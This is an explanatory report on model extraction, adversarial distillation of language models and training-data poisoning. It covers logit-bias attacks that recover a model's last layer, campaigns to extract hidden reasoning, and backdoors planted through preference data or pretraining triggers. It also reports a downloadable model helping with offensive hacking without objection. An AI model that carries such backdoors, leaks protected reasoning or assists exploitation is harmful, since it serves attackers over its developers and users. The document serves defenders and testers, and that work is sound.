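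In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reported full recovery of networks from their output labels alone. The networks had layers of 16 neurons and were trained on real images. Recovery took about 5.3 billion queries with four hidden layers and about 106 billion with six. The copies agreed with the originals at least 98% of the time, although this was measured on random noise rather than images. The method may not work on much deeper networks, because *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some neurons almost never switch, and that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

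### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A large language model has far too many layers for these attacks, but its last layer has a different weakness. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The last layer calculates these scores by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a table of weights. The list might have a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens.

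If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and an internal list of two numbers, u and v, its scores might be u, v and u + v. The third score is then the sum of the first two for every prompt. An attacker who sees a few sets of scores will notice this and can conclude that the model computes them from only two numbers. For a real model, the attacker collects scores for several thousand prompts and uses singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, to count how many sets are linearly independent. The count stops rising when it reaches the length of the internal list, known as the model's width. The same calculation gives the last layer's weights, apart from a mixing of the internal numbers that the attacker can't determine from the scores.

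Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried this out on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a number, called the logit bias, to any token's score. The team added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five next to a reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find how far each token's real score was from the reference token's, and repeated this for the other tokens to get a full set of scores.

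| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

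A model's last layer can't generate text on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a copied last layer and no obvious way to reach the layers before it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers a feed-forward block from inside a language model, but only by feeding numbers directly into that block, which customers of a hosted model can't do.

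OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In March 2024, a user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. This blocked the most efficient version of the attack. A slower version needs no log-probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model starts to choose it, which shows how far the token's score was below the top token's. In the team's tests, the best such method took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the blocked version.

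*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that the slower version can recover more information. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which token has the highest score, so in theory this shared amount stays hidden, but the way computers round numbers can reveal it. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap between one storable number and the next doubles at every power of two, so a score just above 32 is rounded more coarsely than one just below it. By choosing biases that push scores across such a point, Chen and Gong recovered two exact scores in at most 52 queries. They also recovered the entire last layer of a small model using only the tokens the model chose. They tested open-source serving software, not a commercial service. They propose that the software subtract the highest score from all the scores before adding any bias, which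 has little downside for users.

Sources disagree about how widely commercial services still return token scores. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major provider still returning log-probabilities, and only for a few models. Six months later, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models returned scores for the top 20 tokens. Providers may have changed their settings, so a tester should check the interface on the day of the test.

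### A test with a fixed query budget

For the bank's scoring service, a test could go like this:

1. Set the budget. If a shop may request 1,000 scores a day and the bank reviews new shops after 90 days, the attacker gets 90,000 queries.
2. Set aside data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% to compare the two models. Because this gives the attacker realistic inputs, the bank should also run the test with invented payments.
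3. Train surrogates on the first 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 90,000 answers. Try several types of model on the same answers, since this costs no extra queries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes Knockoff Nets.
4. Plot fidelity against the number of queries.
5. Search the best surrogate for evasions, and send them to the real detector.
6. Turn on each defence and repeat, with an attacker who knows about it.

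High fidelity can be misleading. If the detector blocks 1% of payments, a copy that never blocks anything has 99% fidelity, so the bank needs a separate figure for the payments that the detector blocks. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on realistic inputs and on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of each feature. The second figure shows how well the copy matches the detector on unusual payments that a thief might try. Testing a sample of inputs can't prove that two networks always agree. Jagielski and colleagues showed that checking this is computationally intractable in general, even with both sets of weights.

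The curve also needs a baseline, the best model the attacker could have built without querying the bank. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target was an image classifier trained on a billion private photographs. The best copy, which used the target's answers for a tenth of the public ImageNet images, reached 64.5% accuracy. A model trained the same way with the public labels reached 62.5%, so access to the target added only two percentage points.

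A flat or low curve may only mean that the tester trained the surrogate badly. Training with MixMatch produced much more faithful copies than ordinary training did from the same number of answers.

Step 5 tests whether the copy would help a thief. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked their near-exact copies of small networks, every adversarial example they made also fooled the original. For the detector, the testers should count only payments that somebody could actually send, and run the same search for evasions on the baseline model. If evasions found on the baseline work against the detector as often as those found on the copy, the bank's scores haven't helped the thief, and restricting them won't stop this kind of evasion.

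### What the defences cost honest customers

**Rate limits** work best against attacks that already need the most queries. At 1,000 queries a day, Ito and colleagues' smaller networks would take more than 14,000 years to copy. The 4,000 queries in the CIFAR-10 experiment would take four days. An attacker could copy the toy fraud detector, which has three weights and a constant, with four queries. A limit low enough to protect a simple model would make the service useless to shops. An attacker can also get around a limit by opening several accounts.

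**Coarser outputs** hinder some extraction attacks more than others. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimals did not protect logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using only labels. Rounding protected most of their decision trees better, because the attack identified each branch by its exact confidence value, and rounding made branches look the same. Jagielski and colleagues' exact recovery of neural networks fails if the service rounds its scores or returns only labels. But their surrogate copies of the image classifier were almost as faithful when it returned only its top five probabilities out of 1,000.

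If a bank returns only "blocked" or "allowed" to make its fraud model harder to copy, shops can't set their own thresholds. A jeweller may want to refuse any payment with a fraud score above 0.2, while a shop selling phone cases accepts anything below 0.7. Scores rounded to one decimal let both shops do this, but an attacker can still learn roughly what the model's weights are.

The bank could instead add random noise to each score. If the noise is typically 0.05, an attacker can reduce it to about 0.005 by sending the same payment 100 times and averaging the scores. Returning the same score for identical payments prevents this, but the attacker can get around it by varying the amount by a cent. The noise will also push some honest payments close to a shop's threshold onto the wrong side of it.

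Language model providers could stop Carlini and colleagues' attack by removing the logit bias parameter, but developers use that parameter to keep answers in a required format. The team suggests replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses.

**Query monitoring** means watching for customers who behave like attackers. It struggles to detect attacks that send a fixed batch of natural inputs, as Knockoff Nets can, because none of the queries depend on earlier answers. Jagielski and colleagues point out that such attacks bypass detectors based on query patterns. Monitoring can also produce many false alarms. If two of the bank's 2,000 shops are thieves, and the monitor catches both but also flags 1% of the honest shops, about 20 of its 22 alarms will be false.

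Some defences change the model itself. One is Train to Defend, a training method designed to make a network's parameters harder to recover. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeated it in November.

**Watermarks** usually help an owner recognise a copy after the theft. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same ones. If the bank taught its fraud detector to approve certain fraudulent payments, it would be planting a backdoor in its own product. Teaching it to block a few harmless but very unusual payments would be safer, although it might occasionally block a real customer's payment. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) applies the idea to prevention. It alters a language model's scores so that an attacker miscounts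 the model's width, but the changes have to be small enough not to spoil the text.

**Fingerprints** use patterns that a model already has, so they don't reduce its accuracy for customers. Modern language models scale their internal list of numbers to a fixed length before the last layer, so the list always lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse that is different for every model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using the ellipse to identify which model produced an output. To check it, the owner needs log-probabilities from the suspect model, the same kind of output that helps attackers copy a model's last layer. Changing the model's parameters also erases the signature. The method could identify a stolen model file that someone runs unchanged, but not a surrogate trained on the model's answers, which would have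 its own ellipse.

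## Distillation campaigns against language models

Published attacks on hosted language models recover the last layer at most, but a rival can use distillation to copy what a model can do without having its weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers collected from another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Doing this systematically to another company's model without permission is known in the industry as adversarial distillation. During 2026, American companies accused several Chinese developers of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

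### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a rival asks the teacher, "A supplier has emailed new bank details. Should I pay?" The teacher's answer starts with "Call", which the student would have given a probability of 5%. The loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make "Call" more likely. Once the probability reaches 60%, the loss is about 0.5. The program does the same for every later word in the answer.

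The rival never sees the teacher's probabilities, but the student can learn them from repeated samples. Say the teacher starts with "Call" 70% of the time and "Check" 30% of the time. If the student gives these words probabilities q₁ and q₂, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q₁ − 0.3 ln q₂

which is lowest when q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.3. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in this calculation, so the student can have a different design and far fewer parameters. After enough examples of one kind of work, such as fixing faulty code, the student also gets better at problems that the teacher never answered. A rival building a product wants those skills and has little use for fidelity.

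The teacher's reasoning makes better training material than its answers alone. Current models write out their reasoning before they reply, in text that engineers call the chain of thought. For 17 × 24, the answer "408" gives the student one number to imitate, while the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 show it a method that works for other numbers. Real reasoning also contains abandoned approaches and corrections, as Infosecurity Magazine points out in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI therefore shows users only a summary and calls the full text protected reasoning.

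A rival can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts at a task, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the student's weights so that it earns higher grades. The student learns to match the teacher's judgement without imitating its wording.

### Why safeguards may not carry over

The student learns only from the answers the rival collects from the teacher. A million answers to coding questions contain few refusals, so a student trained on them gets little practice at refusing. It also can't learn filters that run outside the teacher, because they aren't part of the answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour such as resistance to jailbreaks. Harmless examples can also teach dangerous skills, because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

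The student's developer can still add safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with offensive hacking without objection. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known browser flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their outer safeguards switched off. The results show that a capable model was available with weak safeguards, but not whether distillation was the reason, since a developer that trained a model entirely on its own data could also leave safeguards out.

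### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
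| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, image recognition, and later Claude's reasoning | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic's post includes no response from any of the three companies.

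OpenAI made similar claims to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. In June, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude through 28.8 million interactions. Alibaba denied wrongdoing.

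Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. In September, Anthropic again accused Moonshot, this time of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The same month, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

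In October, Anthropic said that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because it consists of the accusers' own logs. In one outside study, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions gave several downloadable models the first few words of reasoning from closed American models and compared what followed. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued some passages in strikingly similar words, while a DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".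 Moonshot could, for example, have picked up the text from a public dataset or bought it from a data supplier.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning. The campaign began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fit a suspicious pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by July 28.

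OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. It attributed a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but did not say how many of the users that group included. It was unsure whether one organisation was behind all the activity it saw.

The operators manipulated interactions with OpenAI's models until hidden reasoning came back in readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI's interface gives customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with their next request, and this allowed some of the methods to move reasoning out of the conversation that had produced it. Outside researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies closed them after a private warning. Those weaknesses could also expose passwords that a user had typed into a conversation, so they threatened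 people with no connection to distillation.

The first repairs missed a route. The security company Xint found it in August, and OpenAI closed it on October 23.

### OpenAI's test of its new safeguards

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported how well its defences resisted automated attackers that tried to recover reasoning the model had produced for either an earlier request or the current one.

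| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Each figure is an average attack success rate across six attacking models. The attackers were adaptive but saw only what an outside user would see. The first column is for GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it in September. OpenAI has since begun adding some of the new protections to it, so the 54.0% figure no longer applies to the live product.

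An attacker can target whichever kind of reasoning is easier to extract. Before the change, that was reasoning from an earlier request, which attempts in testing extracted 54.0% of the time. Now it is reasoning from the current request, at 0.9%. If real attempts succeeded at these rates, collecting 10,000 pieces of reasoning would have taken about 18,500 attempts before the change and would take about 1.1 million now. A low success rate helps more against distillation than against jailbreaks, because a distiller needs thousands of successes, while a single jailbreak may be enough to do harm. But some campaigns send more than a million requests, so OpenAI also has to catch the accounts that send them.

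The comparison changes the model and the safeguards at the same time, so it can't show how much either contributed. The average could also obscure one strong attacker's results. If each attacking model made the same number of attempts, the average would still be 0.2% if five always failed and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time. OpenAI ran the test itself and gave no figure for how often the new safeguards block honest requests.

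OpenAI trained the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, using past successful attacks as examples. Separate filters check requests and outputs, including the values that the model passes to other software, where reasoning might leak without appearing in the reply. The interface also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer changes an earlier message, the system discards all the reasoning after it.

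That last measure inconveniences honest developers. Many of them shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary or by trimming search results. GPT-6.2 may then have to work the problem out again, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers add to a conversation without rewriting it, or shorten it with OpenAI's own tool.

Anthropic reported in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning than before, and that its filters wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of requests. On a service with ten million honest requests a day, that rate could still affect almost 10,000 of them. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which makes repeated probing expensive but means that an innocent customer could pay for a refusal. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*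 notes that Anthropic measured the reduction on its own platform. Attackers may have moved to another provider.

### How much the hidden reasoning is worth

OpenAI also tested whether hiding a teacher model's reasoning limits how well a student model learns from it. It gave a teacher of the same class as Astra programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of one student model. The first copy learned from what a user normally sees (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and exchanges with other software), and the second learned from the exact reasoning. OpenAI then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Both took two hacking tests at several limits on how much text they could produce.

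The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives these scores from OpenAI's charts. The largest limit was about 520,000 tokens, and some kinds of token counted for more than others.

| Stage | Token limit | Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Largest | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
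| Before reinforcement learning | Largest | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after reinforcement learning, the student with exact reasoning was clearly ahead, but only at the largest limit. The other student did better at smaller limits, as the last row shows. One plausible explanation is that exact reasoning teaches a student to work at length, which is a handicap when it has to stop early.

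OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a student gains. The scores support this for students with a lot of computing power per problem. But a rival can make substantial progress without the hidden text. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the other student had before it. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems more likely to slow a well-equipped rival than to stop one. OpenAI used one student model and one training procedure, and plans to try others. Because both students learned from the teacher, the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much skill distillation gave them in total.

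### Why tests of single prompts miss a campaign

A filter may catch some attempts to extract protected reasoning because the prompts look suspicious on their own, but ordinary distillation prompts do not. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might write. Such a prompt becomes evidence of distillation only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

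Looking at one account at a time doesn't help much either, because the operators divide the work:

| Activity | Requests or exchanges | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns Anthropic reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | At least 660 |
| Moonshot's ten days of relayed requests, according to Anthropic | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's busiest two days in July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

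A per-customer limit loose enough for ordinary use would not stop an account that sends four requests in two days. Many of the accounts used in distillation campaigns belong to proxy services, which resell access to models in places where the developer doesn't offer it. Anthropic found one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts when they were banned, and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

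Investigators look for features that accounts share, such as payment methods, network addresses, timing and wording, and then act against the whole group. OpenAI says it has acted against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year. It also exchanges warning signs with other developers, because a network that one company bans may already be active at another.

Linked accounts are not always part of a distillation campaign. If 300 students at a university get the same assignment, they may send nearly identical prompts in the same week from accounts that the university pays for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry association, warns that distillers' methods also have harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

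A developer could test its detection by running a small distillation campaign against its own model. Its testers would share one set of training prompts among a few hundred test accounts, mix in ordinary requests, and count how many answers they collected before the monitoring linked the accounts. They would also count how many real customers the monitoring flagged by mistake.

OpenAI advises other developers to check replies and calls to other software for leaked reasoning, to record every successful attack, and to retry those attacks whenever the safeguards change. These checks suit attempts at extracting reasoning, where a single request can succeed or fail, but they would not reveal a distillation campaign made up of ordinary questions.

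### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Anthropic calls distillation itself a widely used and legitimate method, and the US agencies said the same in their advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts, and efforts to get around the providers' controls.

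"Theft" is an awkward word for this, because the owner still has the model and many of the distillers were paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up revenue on trillions of tokens by blocking them. The Frontier Model Forum more narrowly says that adversarial distillation often involves breaking a developer's terms of use or licence. Anthropic's accusation fits that description, because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the companies used fraudulent accounts to get it.

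A breach of terms is harder to establish against a company that buys a collection of a model's answers from a middleman, because the company may never have accepted the terms. OpenAI tries to deal with middlemen in its revised usage policy, which took effect on November 20. The policy bans customers from using OpenAI's models to write, grade or select training material for a competing model, even on somebody else's behalf, and explicitly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. Services now need approval before they resell direct access to the models.

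Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defended distillation in August as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works". He warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. The accusers have their own interest in the measures they support, which would also hold back their competitors. Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and OpenAI supports both those controls and a law that would let the US government punish foreign distillers.

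Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. The New York Times sued OpenAI over this in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use under US copyright law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

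The charge is a serious objection to the claim that learning from someone's output is wrong in itself. If a model may learn from a novel because it takes in patterns instead of reproducing the book, a distiller can make the same argument about a chatbot's answers. The charge is a weaker defence of false identities and fraudulent accounts, which would break the rules whatever the customer did with the answers. It also doesn't address the safety concern, although that concern applies just as much to any developer that releases a capable model without safeguards, whether or not the model learned from someone else's.

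## How training data and models are poisoned

Unlike distillation, poisoning changes the original model. It is also harder to plan than evasion, because the attacker has to predict how planted training examples will affect a model that nobody has trained yet. A thief using evasion can try an altered payment and see at once whether it went through.

### One problem inside another

The attacker's task has two levels:

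choose the poisoned examples that maximise G(w), where w is the set of weights that minimises the average loss over the clean and poisoned examples together

G measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. For the thief, it could be the probability that the detector lets the €500 transfer through. The bank solves the inner problem every time it trains the detector, without knowing that the thief chose some of the training examples.

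For a simple model, the attacker can solve both levels by hand. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a decision tree, which sorts payments into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each group one fraud probability. One group contains transfers of about €500 to new payees from unfamiliar devices. It has 400 past payments, of which 300 were fraud. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of fraud in the group, so training sets it at 75% and the bank blocks these payments. If the attacker adds k payments with the label "legitimate", and the groups stay the same, the probability becomes

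300/(400 + k)

The bank blocks a payment only when the probability is above 0.5, so 200 poisoned payments are enough.

In this formula, the number of poisoned payments needed depends on how many genuine examples contradict them, not on the size of the rest of the training set. The attacker needs 200 whether the bank has a hundred thousand other records or a hundred million. If the group contained only two payments, both fraudulent, the attacker would need only two poisoned ones.

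Neural networks have no such formula, and retraining one for every possible set of poisoned examples would take too much computation, so attackers use approximations. They can design the examples on a surrogate model and hope that they also work on the target model. Another method, gradient alignment, adjusts the poisoned examples so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training directly for the attacker's goal.

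### Four kinds of poisoning

**Availability poisoning** makes a model worse for everybody. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block real mail. In label flipping, a cruder method, the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, but may have to do this to a large share of the training set.

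Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupt, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

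Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

In a smooth model at its best weights, the exponent a would normally be 2. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its lowest point, the damage grows with the square of that movement. Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.1% would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues' explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. With an exponent of 1.5, the same cut would reduce the damage only about 32-fold. In both cases, small doses do little general harm, so an attacker who can add only a little poison does better to aim at a narrow target.

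**Targeted poisoning** changes the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker chooses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested it on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. They replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker intended 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

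**Clean-label poisoning**, in which the attacker can't set the labels, can serve any of these goals. One technique is feature collision. For example, an attacker might want a network to classify a particular dog photo as a cat. They slightly alter a cat photo so that it still looks like a cat but produces almost the same internal numbers in the network as the dog photo. A human labeller correctly labels the altered photo "cat". The network is then trained to classify anything with those internal numbers as a cat, including the dog photo.

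The experiment on LAION-400M also kept to this limit, because the attacker could replace the pictures but not their captions. But the new pictures didn't have to match the captions, so a person who compared the two might have noticed.

**Backdoor poisoning** ties the attacker's chosen behaviour to a trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced the first such attack, BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The network learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, and natural-looking reflections for other image classifiers. Clean-label backdoors are also possible but usually need more poisoned examples.

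### Planted in training, set off in use

A backdoor attack begins during training, when the attacker links a trigger, such as a patch on a picture, to a behaviour. Once the model is in use, an input must contain the trigger to activate that behaviour; otherwise the model behaves like a clean one. The patch would have no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained to respond to it.

Whether a backdoor can be planted also depends on the type of model. Suppose the bank's data supplier labels 40 frauds of exactly €313.37 "legitimate" so that an accomplice can later send that amount. The toy formula couldn't hold this backdoor because its score rises steadily with the amount, which rules out an exception for one value. A decision tree can hold it by putting that exact amount in a group of its own.

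The attacker doesn't always have to deliver the trigger, because the victim may supply it during ordinary use. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing the name of an AI company, Anthropic, as triggers. Such a path could easily appear when someone at the company asks an AI agent for help with a file. A filter can't simply remove the path, because the agent needs it to do its work.

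### Web pages that change after collection

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and publishing the images themselves would be expensive and legally risky. Anyone who trains on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it may see different images at the same address.

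They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
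| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting about 0.1% of it for under $1,000. To count dataset downloads, the team bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. It found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each image, which lets a downloader reject any image that has changed.

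Wikipedia is harder to poison because volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes, but an attacker can get around this by editing an article just before it is copied into an official snapshot. Developers train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month, because it forbids crawling of its live site. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the attacker can look up how long it took to reach an article last time and add that to the new start time. These predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. The malicious edit stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the website soon afterwards.

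A malicious edit fails if the attacker makes it after the software has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it before the copy is made. Allowing for both, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the copy. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and they expected editing limits and IP address bans to prevent poisoning on that scale. Poisoning a small number of well-chosen articles is more realistic.

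### Labels, feedback and fine-tuning sets

An attacker can also exploit the process that supplies the labels, as the fake customer did with the bank's sixty-day rule. Some industrial plants have a similar weakness because they retrain their intrusion detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in what is normal. NIST describes an attack in which someone feeds in false readings during retraining so that the detector accepts the same readings as normal during a later attack.

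For language models, human preferences often serve as the labels. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer they prefer. A dishonest rater could pick the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, and choose honestly otherwise. Rando and Tramèr showed that preference data poisoned this way can plant a backdoor, so that the phrase makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

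Fine-tuning sets are harder for outsiders to tamper with, because developers usually assemble them privately. But they are far smaller than the web, and developers often pay contractors to write them. If the bank fine-tunes its chat assistant on 5,000 past conversations, an outsider can get text into the set just by chatting with the assistant.

### Downloaded models

A company that downloads a model inherits every earlier choice about its data, code and design. An attacker can poison a model without its original training data. In the TrojNN attack, which NIST describes, the attacker takes somebody else's finished network and uses its weights to work out a suitable trigger. They then retrain the network on outside data containing that trigger and pass on the altered version.

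Fine-tuning a purchased model may not remove a backdoor. Latent backdoors are designed to survive when the buyer retrains only the last few layers on clean data. Architectural backdoors are in the network's structure instead of its learned behaviour, so the attacker needs access to the design or to where the model is trained, such as a cloud service.

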